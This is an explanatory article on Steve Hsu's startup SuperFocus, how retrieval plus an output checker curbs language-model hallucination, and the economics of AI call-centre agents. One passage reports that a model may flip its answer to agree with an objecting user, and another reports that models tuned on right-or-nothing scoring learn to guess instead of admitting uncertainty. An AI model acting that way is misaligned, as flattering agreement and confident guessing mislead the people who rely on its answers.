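# Steve Hsu, SuperFocus and the Reliability of Language Models

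## Who Steve Hsu is, what SuperFocus is, and what hallucination means

Stephen (Steve) Hsu is an American theoretical physicist and a founder of several technology companies. He is a professor of theoretical physics and of scientific computing at Michigan State University, and the subjects of his physics papers include the early universe, black holes and quantum information. In 2000 he took leave from an earlier post at the University of Oregon to start SafeWeb, a service that let people browse the web anonymously. The security company Symantec bought it in 2003. He is also a founder of Genomic Prediction, which develops genetic tests for IVF embryos, and of Othram, a forensic DNA laboratory. His genetics research relies on machine learning. In 2017, for example, he and five collaborators published a method that estimated adult height from DNA to within roughly an inch. Much of what he has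 said publicly about SuperFocus was on his podcast, Manifold.

SuperFocus is a startup that Hsu founded with Tushar Sheth, its chief executive. It builds software around a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, which can then answer questions and follow instructions) so that the model answers from documents its owner trusts. This is meant to stop hallucination, the field's word for a fluent, plausible statement that is false or that the model's sources do not support. Sheth's speaker biography for the Embedded Vision Summit, a trade conference on computer vision, lists degrees in engineering and law from the University of Michigan, legal practice in New York and a period as a policy adviser in the Obama White House. It also describes the company as seed-stage, meaning it has early outside investment, and names Cercano Management, Trust Ventures and Metaplanet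 among the backers. An undated magazine profile, DBusiness' *SuperFocus*, lists the company's location as Ann Arbor, Michigan, and gives it ten employees but no revenue figure. DBusiness takes such details from the companies and does not verify them.

SuperFocus's founding date is unclear. DBusiness gives the year as 2020, as does *Save $10-20K in Bookkeeping Fees With Puzzle* (Robinson, 2023), a customer story written for an accounting-software firm. Hsu's own remarks suggest a later start. In *ChatGPT, LLMs, and AI*, a solo podcast episode from early 2023, he said that he had been working on hallucination with some collaborators, that the question had interested him for the "better part of 2022", and that their startup was "still in stealth mode", or not yet announced. A few months later, in a lecture to physicists at Oxford, he spoke of a startup he had "just co-founded". My guess is that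 the founders may have set up a company in 2020 and turned to hallucination two years later, which would reconcile these statements.

SuperFocus still had a small public presence in 2026. The Embedded Vision Summit (2026) billed Sheth as the company's co-founder and chief executive for a talk on 11 May and a panel the next day. The panel was about systems that interpret images and text together, and its advertised topics included hallucination. The talk was about whether cheap chips can run small language, speech and vision models without help from a data centre. Its abstract, on the summit's site, gives about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as the practical ceiling in many cases, far fewer than in the models behind ChatGPT. The biography attached to Hsu (2026), in *State of AI, Summer 2026*, still listed SuperFocus among his companies. There is little other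 public information about the company's recent state, and none about its revenue, current headcount or number of customers. The chip talk suggests an interest in models that run on a device, but one talk is weak evidence that the company has changed its business.

### Why a model trained on text says false things

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 such steps.

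Training sets those probabilities. The developer shows the network an enormous amount of human writing and, at each position, adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the average of −log P(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole body of text. Hsu argued in both of his 2023 talks that predicting the next word well across all of that writing, though a simple target, requires the network to encode grammar, relations between concepts and a great many facts. He guessed that models of the time had memorised the equivalent of at least hundreds of gigabytes.

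The formula has no term for truth. If a false sentence appears often in the training text, a model that gives it a high probability is working as intended.

Hsu has offered two explanations of hallucination. In the early 2023 episode, he attributed it to the training text, which developers scrape from the internet and much of which is untrue. In the Oxford lecture, he attributed it to the training target. A model trained to match the probabilities found in human writing learns only to produce plausible text. If untrue text were the only cause, developers could cure hallucination by cleaning the text. But if the target is at fault, a model trained entirely on true sentences would still produce false ones, because it would join fragments of true sentences in ways that merely sound right.

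His favourite example, which he uses in both talks, is a user asking ChatGPT what Einstein said about fools. The reply opens with a well-known line about the world being a dangerous place, which Hsu takes to be authentic, and then adds a short second sentence about fools that Einstein never said. After "Einstein famously said", the words of a much-repeated quotation are very probable, so the model reproduces them. The quotation doesn't mention fools, so a further sentence that does fits the question. It also fits the aphoristic tone and the quotation marks, so it too gets a high probability. Nothing in this process compares the sentence with what Einstein wrote. Asking the model afterwards does not help much. Hsu told his audience that if a user asks whether the quotation is literal, the model might answer yes or no, and that if the user objects, it sometimes changes its answer to agree.

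The "dangerous place" line, which Hsu treated as the true half of the answer, is not quite what Einstein wrote either. The quotation site WIST traces it to a letter Einstein wrote in March 1953 about the cellist Pablo Casals. Einstein praised Casals for seeing that the world is in greater danger from people who tolerate or encourage evil than from those who commit it. WIST lists the popular wording among the variants and paraphrases. The fact-checking site Snopes looked at a similar line, found scores of examples with no source, date or place, and arrived at the same passage on Casals.

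The two errors illustrate his two explanations. The model could have copied the first, since the paraphrase appears in quotation marks all over the internet. It made up the second, the sentence about fools. Cleaner training text would help with the first error but might not help with the second.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues later treated the second kind of error more formally. They argue that a model trained in the usual way will make errors even if its training text contains none. They show that generating valid answers is at least as hard as judging whether proposed answers are valid, because the more often a model would misjudge proposed answers, the higher the lower bound on its rate of false output. A model can learn to judge facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling. Arbitrary facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, offer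 no pattern to learn, and one that appears only once in the training text is hard to tell from a plausible fake. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage of training.

A model could still reply that it does not know, and developers could reward such replies when they train it further, after the next-word stage, with human ratings and other feedback. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models for the guessing that persists. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know." A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so a model tuned to score well learns to guess every time. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points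 for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the average score only when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, for instance, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model that is 60% sure scores better on average by saying it doesn't know.

Compared with this, Hsu's Oxford explanation holds up well and his earlier one looks incomplete. False text adds errors, but models would still make errors without it. In 2023 he left out the role of testing.

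### Two rates that share a name

At Oxford, Hsu showed a chart that OpenAI had published about a month earlier with GPT-4, then its newest model. He read it as showing that GPT-4 still hallucinated 20 to 30% of the time. As an illustration, he said that if you asked for Freeman Dyson's five greatest papers, it could easily invent three of them. The percentage on the chart is a share of all the questions in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI had written those questions to trip models up, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often GPT-4 misled ordinary users.

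Figures from autumn 2026 can look worse. The firm Artificial Analysis tests models' factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate for each model. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

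Hsu's 20 to 30% and the 2026 figures can't be put on the same scale, so they don't show that models hallucinate twice as much as they did in 2023. The AA-Omniscience rate leaves out every question the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, gets 3 wrong and declines 2, its error rate over all questions is 3%, but its AA-Omniscience rate is 3 out of 5, or 60%. A weaker model that answers 40 correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 54 makes twice as many errors, but its AA-Omniscience rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. The two measures can therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders.

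The newer figures are relevant to what causes hallucination. All four models are first trained to predict the next word, yet one guesses nearly fifteen times as often as another when it lacks the answer. Their effort settings differ, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by next-word prediction alone. It fits the view of Kalai and colleagues that what developers reward afterwards matters a good deal.

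### True of the world, or true to the documents

Both of those rates concern factual accuracy, or whether an answer is true. SuperFocus aimed instead for what researchers call faithfulness, which means that an answer says only what the supplied documents support, whether or not those documents are right.

An answer can be faithful to its source without being true, or true without being faithful. Suppose a shop's staff handbook gives the closing time as six o'clock, but last week the owner moved it to eight without updating the handbook. A customer asks the shop's chatbot, which has the handbook as its source, when the shop closes. The answer "six" is faithful but false. The answer "eight", which the model might have found on a newer web page, is true but unfaithful.

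SuperFocus uses "hallucination" in the sense of unfaithfulness to a source. DBusiness, in its profile of the company, explains it as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". When he introduced the idea in early 2023, Hsu contrasted ChatGPT, whose users cannot be sure that its output is correct, with a system whose output is at least "correct according to some defined ground truth". The system's owner defines that ground truth by choosing a set of documents and declaring them true. This set is the trusted corpus, which Hsu also calls the system's memory. By the time of the Oxford lecture, he counted any fact that the model brought in from its general training as a fault to catch, even if the fact was correct, because it had not come from the corpus.

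A business can sensibly want this. An insurer would rather its system quoted the policy as written than changed it using general knowledge. But whether an answer passes then depends on which documents are chosen, as the Einstein quotation shows. Hsu imagined answering that question from a corpus of everything Einstein wrote or is on record as saying. The sentence about fools fails against that corpus, and so does the popular "dangerous place" wording if the system offers it as a direct quotation, although that wording would pass against a corpus of popular quotation books.

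## How SuperFocus ties a model's answers to trusted documents

Once an owner has chosen a corpus, SuperFocus uses an attached memory to keep the model's answers inside it. This memory is a store of documents outside the network that the software searches afresh for every question, and in Hsu's account it is what prevents hallucination. When a listener at Oxford suggested that a model trained on the corpus alone would go back to hallucinating, Hsu agreed. He took a similar view of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on specialised text. SuperFocus might do this to make a model good at the language of a particular trade, he told Justin Grammens in *Steve Hsu* (2023), an episode of the podcast Conversations on Applied AI.

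Nearly everything public about the design comes from Hsu. The Oxford lecture has the fullest description, and the early 2023 episode and the Grammens interview add details. Hsu told Grammens about patent filings but didn't say what they covered. Outsiders can follow the outline of the system but can't inspect its code, its search method or the training of its smaller models.

### One question, step by step

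One of Hsu's examples at Oxford used a system whose corpus was a psychology textbook. The question was how John Watson applied Ivan Pavlov's principles to learned fears. Pavlov had trained dogs to salivate at a signal by pairing it with food, and Watson used the same kind of pairing to make a baby afraid of a rat. Hsu showed only the finished answer, but his diagram of the system makes it possible to trace roughly how the system gets from question to answer.

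Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the textbook into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, where arrows for related passages point in nearly the same direction. A common measure of closeness between a question q and a passage p is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, (q · p) / (|q| |p|). It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and is near 0 when the question and passage have little to do with each other. Hsu has not said which measure SuperFocus used. Unlike a keyword search, a search by embedding can match a question about a frightened baby to a passage on "conditioned emotional responses", although the two share no words.

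When the question arrives, a small language model that SuperFocus trained for the language of one narrow job breaks it into parts. Here the parts might be "What were Pavlov's principles?" and "What did Watson do with them?" The software then fetches the closest chunks for each part. Splitting the question helps because a textbook may explain Pavlov's work with dogs many pages before Watson's experiment on a baby, and a single search could find one passage and miss the other.

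The software next writes a prompt containing the question, the fetched chunks and an instruction to answer only from those chunks. It sends the prompt to a large model, which at the time could be GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama 2. The software uses the large model to interpret the question and write good English, and the facts are supposed to come from the chunks.

The draft then goes to another small model, which searches the corpus again and compares the draft with what it finds. If the draft adds that Watson later regretted the experiment, and no passage supports this, the checker can return the draft with a note of what the corpus does support. The large model then revises it. This may take several rounds. The user sees an answer only after this process ends, along with a menu that opens the passages behind it. If the corpus has nothing relevant, the system is supposed to reply that it can't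 answer, and perhaps invite the user to rephrase. Hsu told Grammens that this was a perfectly acceptable response.

Conventional hard-coded software handles some of these steps, and the models handle the rest. Each additional step takes time. Hsu told Grammens that once the system worked well, the engineers noticed it had become slow, so they also had to work on making it faster.

Hsu compared the arrangement to the *New Yorker*. In his comparison, the large model is a brilliant writer who is sometimes high while working, the small model at the front is an editor who keeps the writer on the subject, and the small model at the end is a fact checker who goes through every line before publication. The comparison fits well in that a fact checker relies on sources rather than on whether a sentence sounds right. But SuperFocus's checker can consult only the corpus that supplied the draft, while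 a human fact checker can also phone people.

### What was standard and what was extra

Much of this was already common practice. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the general technique of finding relevant passages and giving them to a model along with the question. *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), compares it to giving the model an open-book exam. Researchers were publishing on RAG by 2020, so the chunks, embeddings, search and prompt containing the passages were all standard when Hsu described them. Splitting the question is a refinement, and many RAG systems do similar processing before or after the main steps.

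The output check, the loop and the enforced refusal go beyond the simplest form of RAG, which sends the model's first draft straight to the user. Nothing in that simple form prevents the model from mixing the passages with things it absorbed in training. A developer can write a prompt asking the model to decline when the passages don't contain the answer, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. If it doesn't, a separate checker may still catch the violation.

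Suppose the large model makes an unsupported statement in a share e of its drafts, and the checker catches a share c of those and gets them properly fixed. The share of answers that still go out wrong is e(1 − c). With invented numbers, if 10 drafts in 100 contain errors and the checker catches nine in ten, one bad answer in 100 reaches the user. But the checker may not catch every kind of error equally well. If the first search missed a paragraph containing an exception to a rule, the checker's search of the same corpus may miss it too, and the draft will then look correct.

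### The textbook test

In the early 2023 episode, Hsu said that SuperFocus had tested the system on the most popular textbooks in introductory psychology, world history, government and introductory biology, usually loading a thousand to a few thousand pages at a time. The largest corpus it had tried was around 10,000 pages. The test questions came from the ends of the textbooks' chapters. A person then had to check each answer against the passages the system cited, which Hsu called a little laborious. He also described a variant in which a system focused on one textbook answers the chapter questions from another book on the same subject.

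The reported score varies. In that episode Hsu put it at "pretty close to a hundred percent", and a few months later at Oxford he said "99% plus". The magazine DBusiness attributes a figure of 100 percent to the founders. These figures may come from separate rounds of testing, or they may describe the same round more or less precisely. SuperFocus does not appear to have published the number of questions, a written protocol or the answers that failed, and no one outside the company has publicly reported repeating the test.

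The unreported number of questions matters because a system with a true error rate of nearly 6% still has about a one in twenty chance of answering 50 in a row correctly. Showing with the usual 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes roughly 300 straight correct answers. Four textbooks contain plenty of chapter questions, so the founders may have tested that many, but they haven't said so.

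The test also provides little evidence of whether the system declines questions its corpus can't answer. Textbook authors write chapter questions to be answerable from the chapter, so a system that never declined could still score 100%. Questions from a rival textbook would test this better, because the corpus would not answer some of them. Hsu gave no separate score for such questions.

If the 99% figure is right, 10 out of every 1,000 answers are wrong. Provided that errors are independent of one another, someone who asks ten questions has about a 90% chance (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times) of getting ten correct answers, and someone who asks a hundred has a 37% chance of getting all of them right. That error rate is acceptable for a student with the textbook open, but more worrying for a company whose customers will act on the answers without checking them.

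An answer counted as wrong if it added details that weren't in the textbook, even if they might be true. Hsu's example was a question about Carl Jung and Sigmund Freud. The psychology textbook had only a few remarks about them, mainly that Jung was a disciple of Freud and that the two later broke with each other. But people have written novels and stage plays about the relationship, and a large model has absorbed a lot of this material. Without constraints, it would add details that might be historical or fictional. Hsu said that his design suppressed them.

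Freud and Jung sailed to America together in 1909, but if the textbook leaves out the voyage, the checker rejects an answer that mentions it. To accept true facts from outside the textbook, the checker would have to tell them from false ones, and it could only do that by relying on a model's own memory, which the design was meant to avoid. Checking whether a claim is in a passage is also easier than checking whether it is true.

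### Where trusted documents still fail

Hsu told the Oxford audience that his company had largely solved hallucination. A textbook is a favourable test of that claim because professional editors have checked it, its content doesn't change from week to week, and the questions fit it. Legal research is a much harder test, and companies selling similar systems for it made similar claims. A Thomson Reuters executive said in 2024 that RAG had reduced hallucinations in one of the company's products to nearly zero, and some providers guaranteed "hallucination-free" citations.

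Magesh and colleagues, at Stanford and Yale, independently tested these claims. They wrote more than 200 legal queries designed to expose weaknesses and registered the set in advance so they couldn't change it after seeing results. They ran the queries on Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4 for comparison, then read the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

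The legal products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the queries. Lexis+ AI was at the lower end and answered 65% of the queries accurately. Westlaw was at the upper end and answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, such as refusals or statements without a source, to more than 60% of the queries, so a tool can hallucinate less partly because it gives fewer complete answers. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to a chart from the study reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval clearly reduced hallucinations, but by much less than the advertising implied.

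These figures don't estimate SuperFocus's error rate, because the queries were deliberately hard, a legal database is far larger than 10,000 pages, and the study measured truth as well as faithfulness. The tested products are also old. LLRX notes that the tests date from May 2024, and beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for the same reason. However, the same item reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. This shows that the problem persisted, though one brief can't establish a rate.

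Hsu's kind of design would also miss several of the errors the study describes. Asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from the *Casey* decision, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real decision and no doubt belongs in a legal library, so a checker that only looks for a trusted passage supporting the answer would find one. The shop with the out-of-date staff handbook has the same problem on a smaller scale. Hsu conceded this to Grammens when he said that a phone company's website would have the needed information as long as the company kept it up to date.

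Other failures start in the search. Most systems look for passages that resemble the question, but Magesh and colleagues point out that in law a close match can come from the wrong state, the wrong decade or a rule with special conditions. The right passage may use quite different words. If the search misses it, the model will either refuse when it shouldn't or give a confident answer that leaves out the exception. Hsu's remedy was to keep the subject narrow. He guessed that customers of a phone maker ask no more than about a thousand distinct kinds of question, and that the company could write good answers to the common ones in a few days and add them to the corpus. That would prevent many missed passages, but it would not help a lawyer with a new case.

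A model can also misstate a source when it has the right text in front of it. Westlaw's tool attributed a nonexistent paragraph to the federal bankruptcy rules. Magesh and colleagues suggest that if a model's training text contained far more about a general rule than about an exception, the model may follow its training over the passage it has just received. This is the error an output check is best suited to catch, because the model's sentence can be compared directly with the source.

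Some questions can't be answered from the documents alone. Suppose a phone company's corpus lists Italy among the countries where roaming is free, and a customer asks about Sicily. Refusing to answer would be silly, but to answer, the system has to use the fact that Sicily is part of Italy, which is not in the corpus. Hsu wanted the large model for its language rather than its knowledge, but the two can't be sharply separated. At the end of the Oxford lecture, he acknowledged that the model also supplies reasoning and "some concepts about base reality". Somebody has to decide how many such concepts to allow, and each one is a small exception to the rule that answers must come from the documents.

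Hsu's claim seems plausible when the corpus is short, stable and well edited and plainly answers the question, though even then the evidence for it is the founders' own word. The claim was too strong as a general statement about answering from documents.

### Whether better models make the memory unnecessary

Hsu expected an architecture like SuperFocus's to remain necessary as language models improved, and they have improved greatly since 2023. Hsu told Grammens that he had warned founders of OpenAI whom he knew that next-word prediction would not get rid of hallucination, and that they had told him to wait for GPT-4. When it came out, he read its published tests as showing an accuracy of 80 or 85%, but he thought a business needed 99%. He said that better foundation models would "almost certainly" not solve the problem by themselves, and he didn't see how anyone could reach 99% without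 an architecture like his, which he had a commercial interest in promoting. The question came up again in April 2025, when Azeem Azhar interviewed him for Exponential View's *The difference between early and late AI adopters* (2025), which still introduced SuperFocus as a startup that tackles hallucination.

Later measurements partly support him. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) distinguishes getting a fact wrong when the documents contain it from fabrication, which it measures by asking about people or things that do not exist in the documents. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, very roughly 50 to 100 pages, the Chinese model GLM-4.5 fabricated nothing, but its overall faithfulness was 94.7%, so about one answer in twenty was wrong even though the model had the information it needed. With 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 88.3%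 of the questions about the documents' contents but invented answers to 30.4% of the questions about things that were not in them. A test like SuperFocus's, which had only chapter questions, would have made DeepSeek-V3 look far safer than it was.

A larger study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), ran 35 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) more than 4,000 times around the end of 2025. The lowest fabrication rate was 1.19%, again from GLM-4.5. At 128,000 tokens the lowest rate was 3.19%, and only 5 of the 26 models tested at that length stayed below 10%. Some models much bigger than GLM-4.5 fabricated more than a quarter of the time, so a model's size is a poor guide to how often it fabricates. Most of the models fabricated less when allowed more randomness than when made to always choose the most probable next token.

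The best closed models are not among those 35, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. But the effect of length favours Hsu's design. If fabrication rises with the amount of text, it is still worth giving a model five relevant pages instead of five hundred, even though many models can now take in a whole manual at once. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) also suggests that retrieval helps, though its samples are so small that the difference could easily be luck. Google's NotebookLM, which uses RAG and cites its passages, hallucinated in 2 of 15 answers about a set of documents, compared with 4 of 10 for Gemini, which read the documents directly, and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT's Projects feature.

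Models will need some form of external memory however good they get, because training can't supply a change that an insurer made to its policy this morning. It is harder to predict whether a separate checker will remain worth using. Suppose the checker catches nine in ten bad drafts and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If the large model makes errors in 10 of every 100 drafts, about five in six flags are correct, which justifies the delay. If it makes errors in only one of every 100, the checker raises about two false alarms for every real error it catches. It still catches most of the remaining errors, but with much more delay and many more good drafts sent back unnecessarily for each one.

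## Hsu's case for narrow AI in business

Hsu planned for SuperFocus to sell narrow AI, by which he means a system built for one limited job, such as answering one company's customer calls. In the early 2023 episode, he argued that existing models were good enough at language for this work. People could make themselves understood to a model and understand its replies, so his applications did not have to wait for a better one.

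A limited job has a limited body of correct answers. Hsu's example was support for a large-screen television, where the corpus might be the product manual and a hundred pages of scripts. Customers describe the same problem in many ways, and the model has to match each description to the right question, such as question 242, and give the scripted answer. In a Manifold episode from mid-2024, Hsu contrasted this "finite universe" with the job of a search company such as Perplexity, which has to cover the whole internet. He said SuperFocus could build "more or less completely reliable AIs" for such a small universe. An employer could then use one in place of a paid worker.

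Hsu therefore expected many firms to sell access to similar foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, and to compete on price and quality until the models became a commodity. He thought the gains would then go to the application layer, the companies and software that turn foundation models into products for particular users. He called this view slightly contrarian because many venture capitalists expected the dozen or so companies that could afford to train large models to dominate.

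The claim about language is the safest part of the argument. The claim about reliability is weaker, since it relies on the founders' own 99% figure and assumes that the documents cover the job. The conclusion about profits also depends on an assumption Hsu did not defend, that the software around the model is hard to copy. If it is easy to copy, competition will push down its price too.

### From textbooks to televisions

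SuperFocus began with education. In early 2023 Hsu said it was about to launch a website where students could question an AI tied to their textbook. He imagined a professor picking sections and having the AI summarise them, then quiz the class. The Sunday Times' podcast interview *SuperFocus.ai's Stephen Hsu* calls these tutors "AI study buddies".

The products DBusiness lists are co-pilots, which assist an employee. One compares insurance policies and answers questions about them. Another summarises financial documents such as transaction agreements and public filings. A third, for corporate travel, turns the rules of airlines, hotels, car-rental firms and railways into step-by-step instructions.

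By mid-2024 Hsu was mostly describing voice agents that talk to customers directly. This is harder than assisting an employee with a co-pilot, because the employee can notice a mistake before the customer hears it. It also has to be done faster. Hsu said that a pause of more than two seconds feels strange on the phone, so the software had about that long to transcribe the caller's words, consult the memory, compose a reply and speak it. This left little time for the repeated checking in his original design.

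The largest project he described was for a maker of smart televisions, which he didn't name. The agent could troubleshoot all 300 models the company had sold over more than 20 years, and Hsu said it was close to being deployed. He had also shown the technology in Singapore to executives of Teleperformance, one of the world's largest customer-support contractors. Teleperformance then used it in demonstrations at the openings of its AI labs in Seoul, Tokyo and Shanghai. This suggests that Teleperformance found the system impressive enough to show its own clients, but neither company appears to have published results on how it performs over thousands of real calls.

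### The forecast for the Philippines

Much of the work that Hsu wanted to automate is in business process outsourcing (BPO), the industry that runs call centres and office work for other companies. He valued the industry at about $40 billion a year, or a tenth of the Philippine economy. In December 2023 he went to Manila to demonstrate SuperFocus to BPO companies. His blog post about the trip, *SuperFocus, AI, and Philippine Call Centers* (2024), describes an AI whose memory comes from the manuals that call centres use to train people. Hsu compared the effect of AI on the country to a tsunami, and thought the wave would be closer to 600 feet high than to 6.

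He did not say when the wave would come. He came closest in the mid-2024 episode, when he said that if AI replaced half of these jobs over the next five years, it would be a huge shock to the Philippine economy. He did not say how likely that was.

In his April 2025 interview for Exponential View, Hsu claimed that AI agents could replace 80–90% of call-centre calls. A summary of the episode gives order changes and tracking as examples, but it reports no basis for the figure, such as a test or a count of calls. *The relationship between AI and customer service call centers might surprise you* (Nusca, 2026) reports a similar estimate from the Brookings Institution, that 86% of customer-service tasks have high automation potential. That is also an estimate of what software could do, so it only mildly supports Hsu's claim.

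Even if the figure is right, automating 85% of calls would not necessarily remove 85% of the work. Suppose 85 of every 100 calls are routine and last three minutes each, while the other 15 are hard and last twelve minutes each. The routine calls would take 255 minutes and the hard ones 180, so an agent that handled every routine call would remove 59% of the talking time.

### What an hour of support costs

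In early 2025 Hsu estimated that a US support worker cost about $25 an hour and a Philippine one $5 to $10. He put an AI agent using OpenAI's models at about a tenth of the Philippine figure, or 50 cents to a dollar. He thought a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models, might cut that by another factor of 30, to two or three cents.

His figures for human workers are plausible as the full cost to an employer. Outsource Accelerator, a trade news site, reports that call-centre workers earn $243 to $1,948 a month in the Philippines and $2,866 in the United States. At 40 hours a week, that is about $1.40 to $11 an hour in the Philippines and $16.50 in the United States, not counting offices, equipment and supervisors.

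The DeepSeek figure is more misleading, because a cheaper model cuts only the model's share of the bill. A voice agent also needs phone lines, speech software, engineers, and someone to keep the documents current. If an hour costs 75 cents and the model accounts for 45 cents of that, making the model 30 times cheaper lowers the total to about 32 cents, a saving of a little over half.

The people who take the calls that the agent can't handle cost far more than either model. Suppose they cover 15% of the talking time at $7.50 an hour. With the 75-cent agent, each hour of conversation then costs about $1.76, of which $1.13 pays for people. Even if the agent's whole cost fell 30-fold, to 2.5 cents, the total would still be about $1.15. Moving from an all-human service to the first agent saves $5.74 an hour, while the cheaper model saves another 62 cents. A call centre may therefore gain more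 by raising the share of calls that the agent can finish alone than by switching to a cheaper model.

### Open models and the security objection

Besides price, Hsu cited two reasons for preferring open models. They are fast, which matters when a caller is waiting, and they let the client keep its own data. SuperFocus's prompts contain passages from the client's documents, so an outside firm that runs the model receives those passages, along with whatever the customer typed or said. A client that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own servers and send no data to an outside firm.

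Many of the cheapest open models are Chinese. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party compared these models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid billions to remove it. The chairmen warn that a model's behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, that companies can build a model into other products without disclosing its origin, and that some newer licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that their recommendations include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

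The committees largely agree with Hsu about data, however. They accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Their worry about hidden behaviour is harder to answer. SuperFocus's output check could catch an unsupported statement, but a support agent that can also change orders might do damage without saying anything false. Dependence seems a smaller problem for most uses. The delivery company DoorDash told investigators that it could replace one deeply embedded Chinese model in about six months and most of the others almost immediately.

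### Whether models became a commodity

That ease of switching fits Hsu's commodity prediction. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations, and neither it nor Airbnb had paid the developers anything. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the startup Lindy had reportedly replaced Anthropic's tools with DeepSeek's. Experts cited in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) put the Chinese models six to 12 months behind in capability, so many buyers evidently find older capabilities good enough.

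Customers still pay more for the best models. Hsu (2026) described developers sending easier tasks to cheap Chinese models and harder ones to American models. Chinese models accounted for most of the recent growth in tokens in the data he cited from OpenRouter, which passes requests to whichever model a customer chooses. He said American models might cost five to ten times as much per token, so most of the money could still be going to them. If the two groups processed equal numbers of tokens at those prices, the Chinese models would receive only 9–17% of the spending. Hsu still thought competition could make the trillion-dollar valuations reportedly planned for OpenAI's and Anthropic's share sales too high. The market in 2026 therefore fits his prediction much better for routine language work than for the hardest tasks.

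It is less clear that the gains have gone to independent application companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. This is close to the job Hsu had in mind, but Airbnb adapted the models itself. A large company with good engineers can keep the savings and not use a supplier like SuperFocus.

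Hsu's 2023 prediction about data has done worse. He argued that developers could not find another tenfold increase in good human writing, so future improvements would depend on feedback from people using the models. He expected application companies to collect the most feedback because they would be closest to those users. Cursor, a coding product, provides some support for this, since its maker, Anysphere, built its own Composer 2 model on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. But by summer 2026 Hsu credited recent gains in mathematics and physics largely to examples that professors, postdocs and other experts are paid to write. A model developer can buy those without an application company's help. OpenAI also runs ChatGPT and can learn from its users directly. An application company that promises to leave data with each client gives up some of the feedback that was supposed to be its advantage.

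### Why Hsu thinks firms adopt slowly

Hsu expected companies to be slow to act on these savings. In mid-2024 he said there were almost no large-scale deployments of AI that could really stand in for a worker. He said some would arrive that summer, but adoption would be "much slower than people think", because it was hard to make models behave as a business wanted.

By April 2025 Hsu was putting more weight on obstacles within companies. According to the summary of his Exponential View interview, the replacement of labour was still minuscule. Firms had invested in their existing arrangements and found it difficult to fit an unfamiliar black box into them. Middle and senior managers also had a personal reason to resist, because AI threatened to make their expertise in running large teams obsolete. A year earlier, however, he had said that the owners of BPO companies were very interested in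 working with AI firms, while their workers did not really know what was coming.

A supplier has a reason to blame slow sales on its customers' managers, but the managers may be right to be cautious. Hsu acknowledged in the interview that his company still had to design and test each system carefully for each client, because one wrong statement could offend a loyal customer. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one call in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a company needs about 3,000 consecutive calls without such a failure, and it may have to test again after a change of model or policy. Using a cheaper model does little to reduce the high cost of this work.

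### What has happened to call-centre jobs

Global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Caelan Wilkie-Rogers in Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). Headcount fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so in any of the previous 62. The decline started in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

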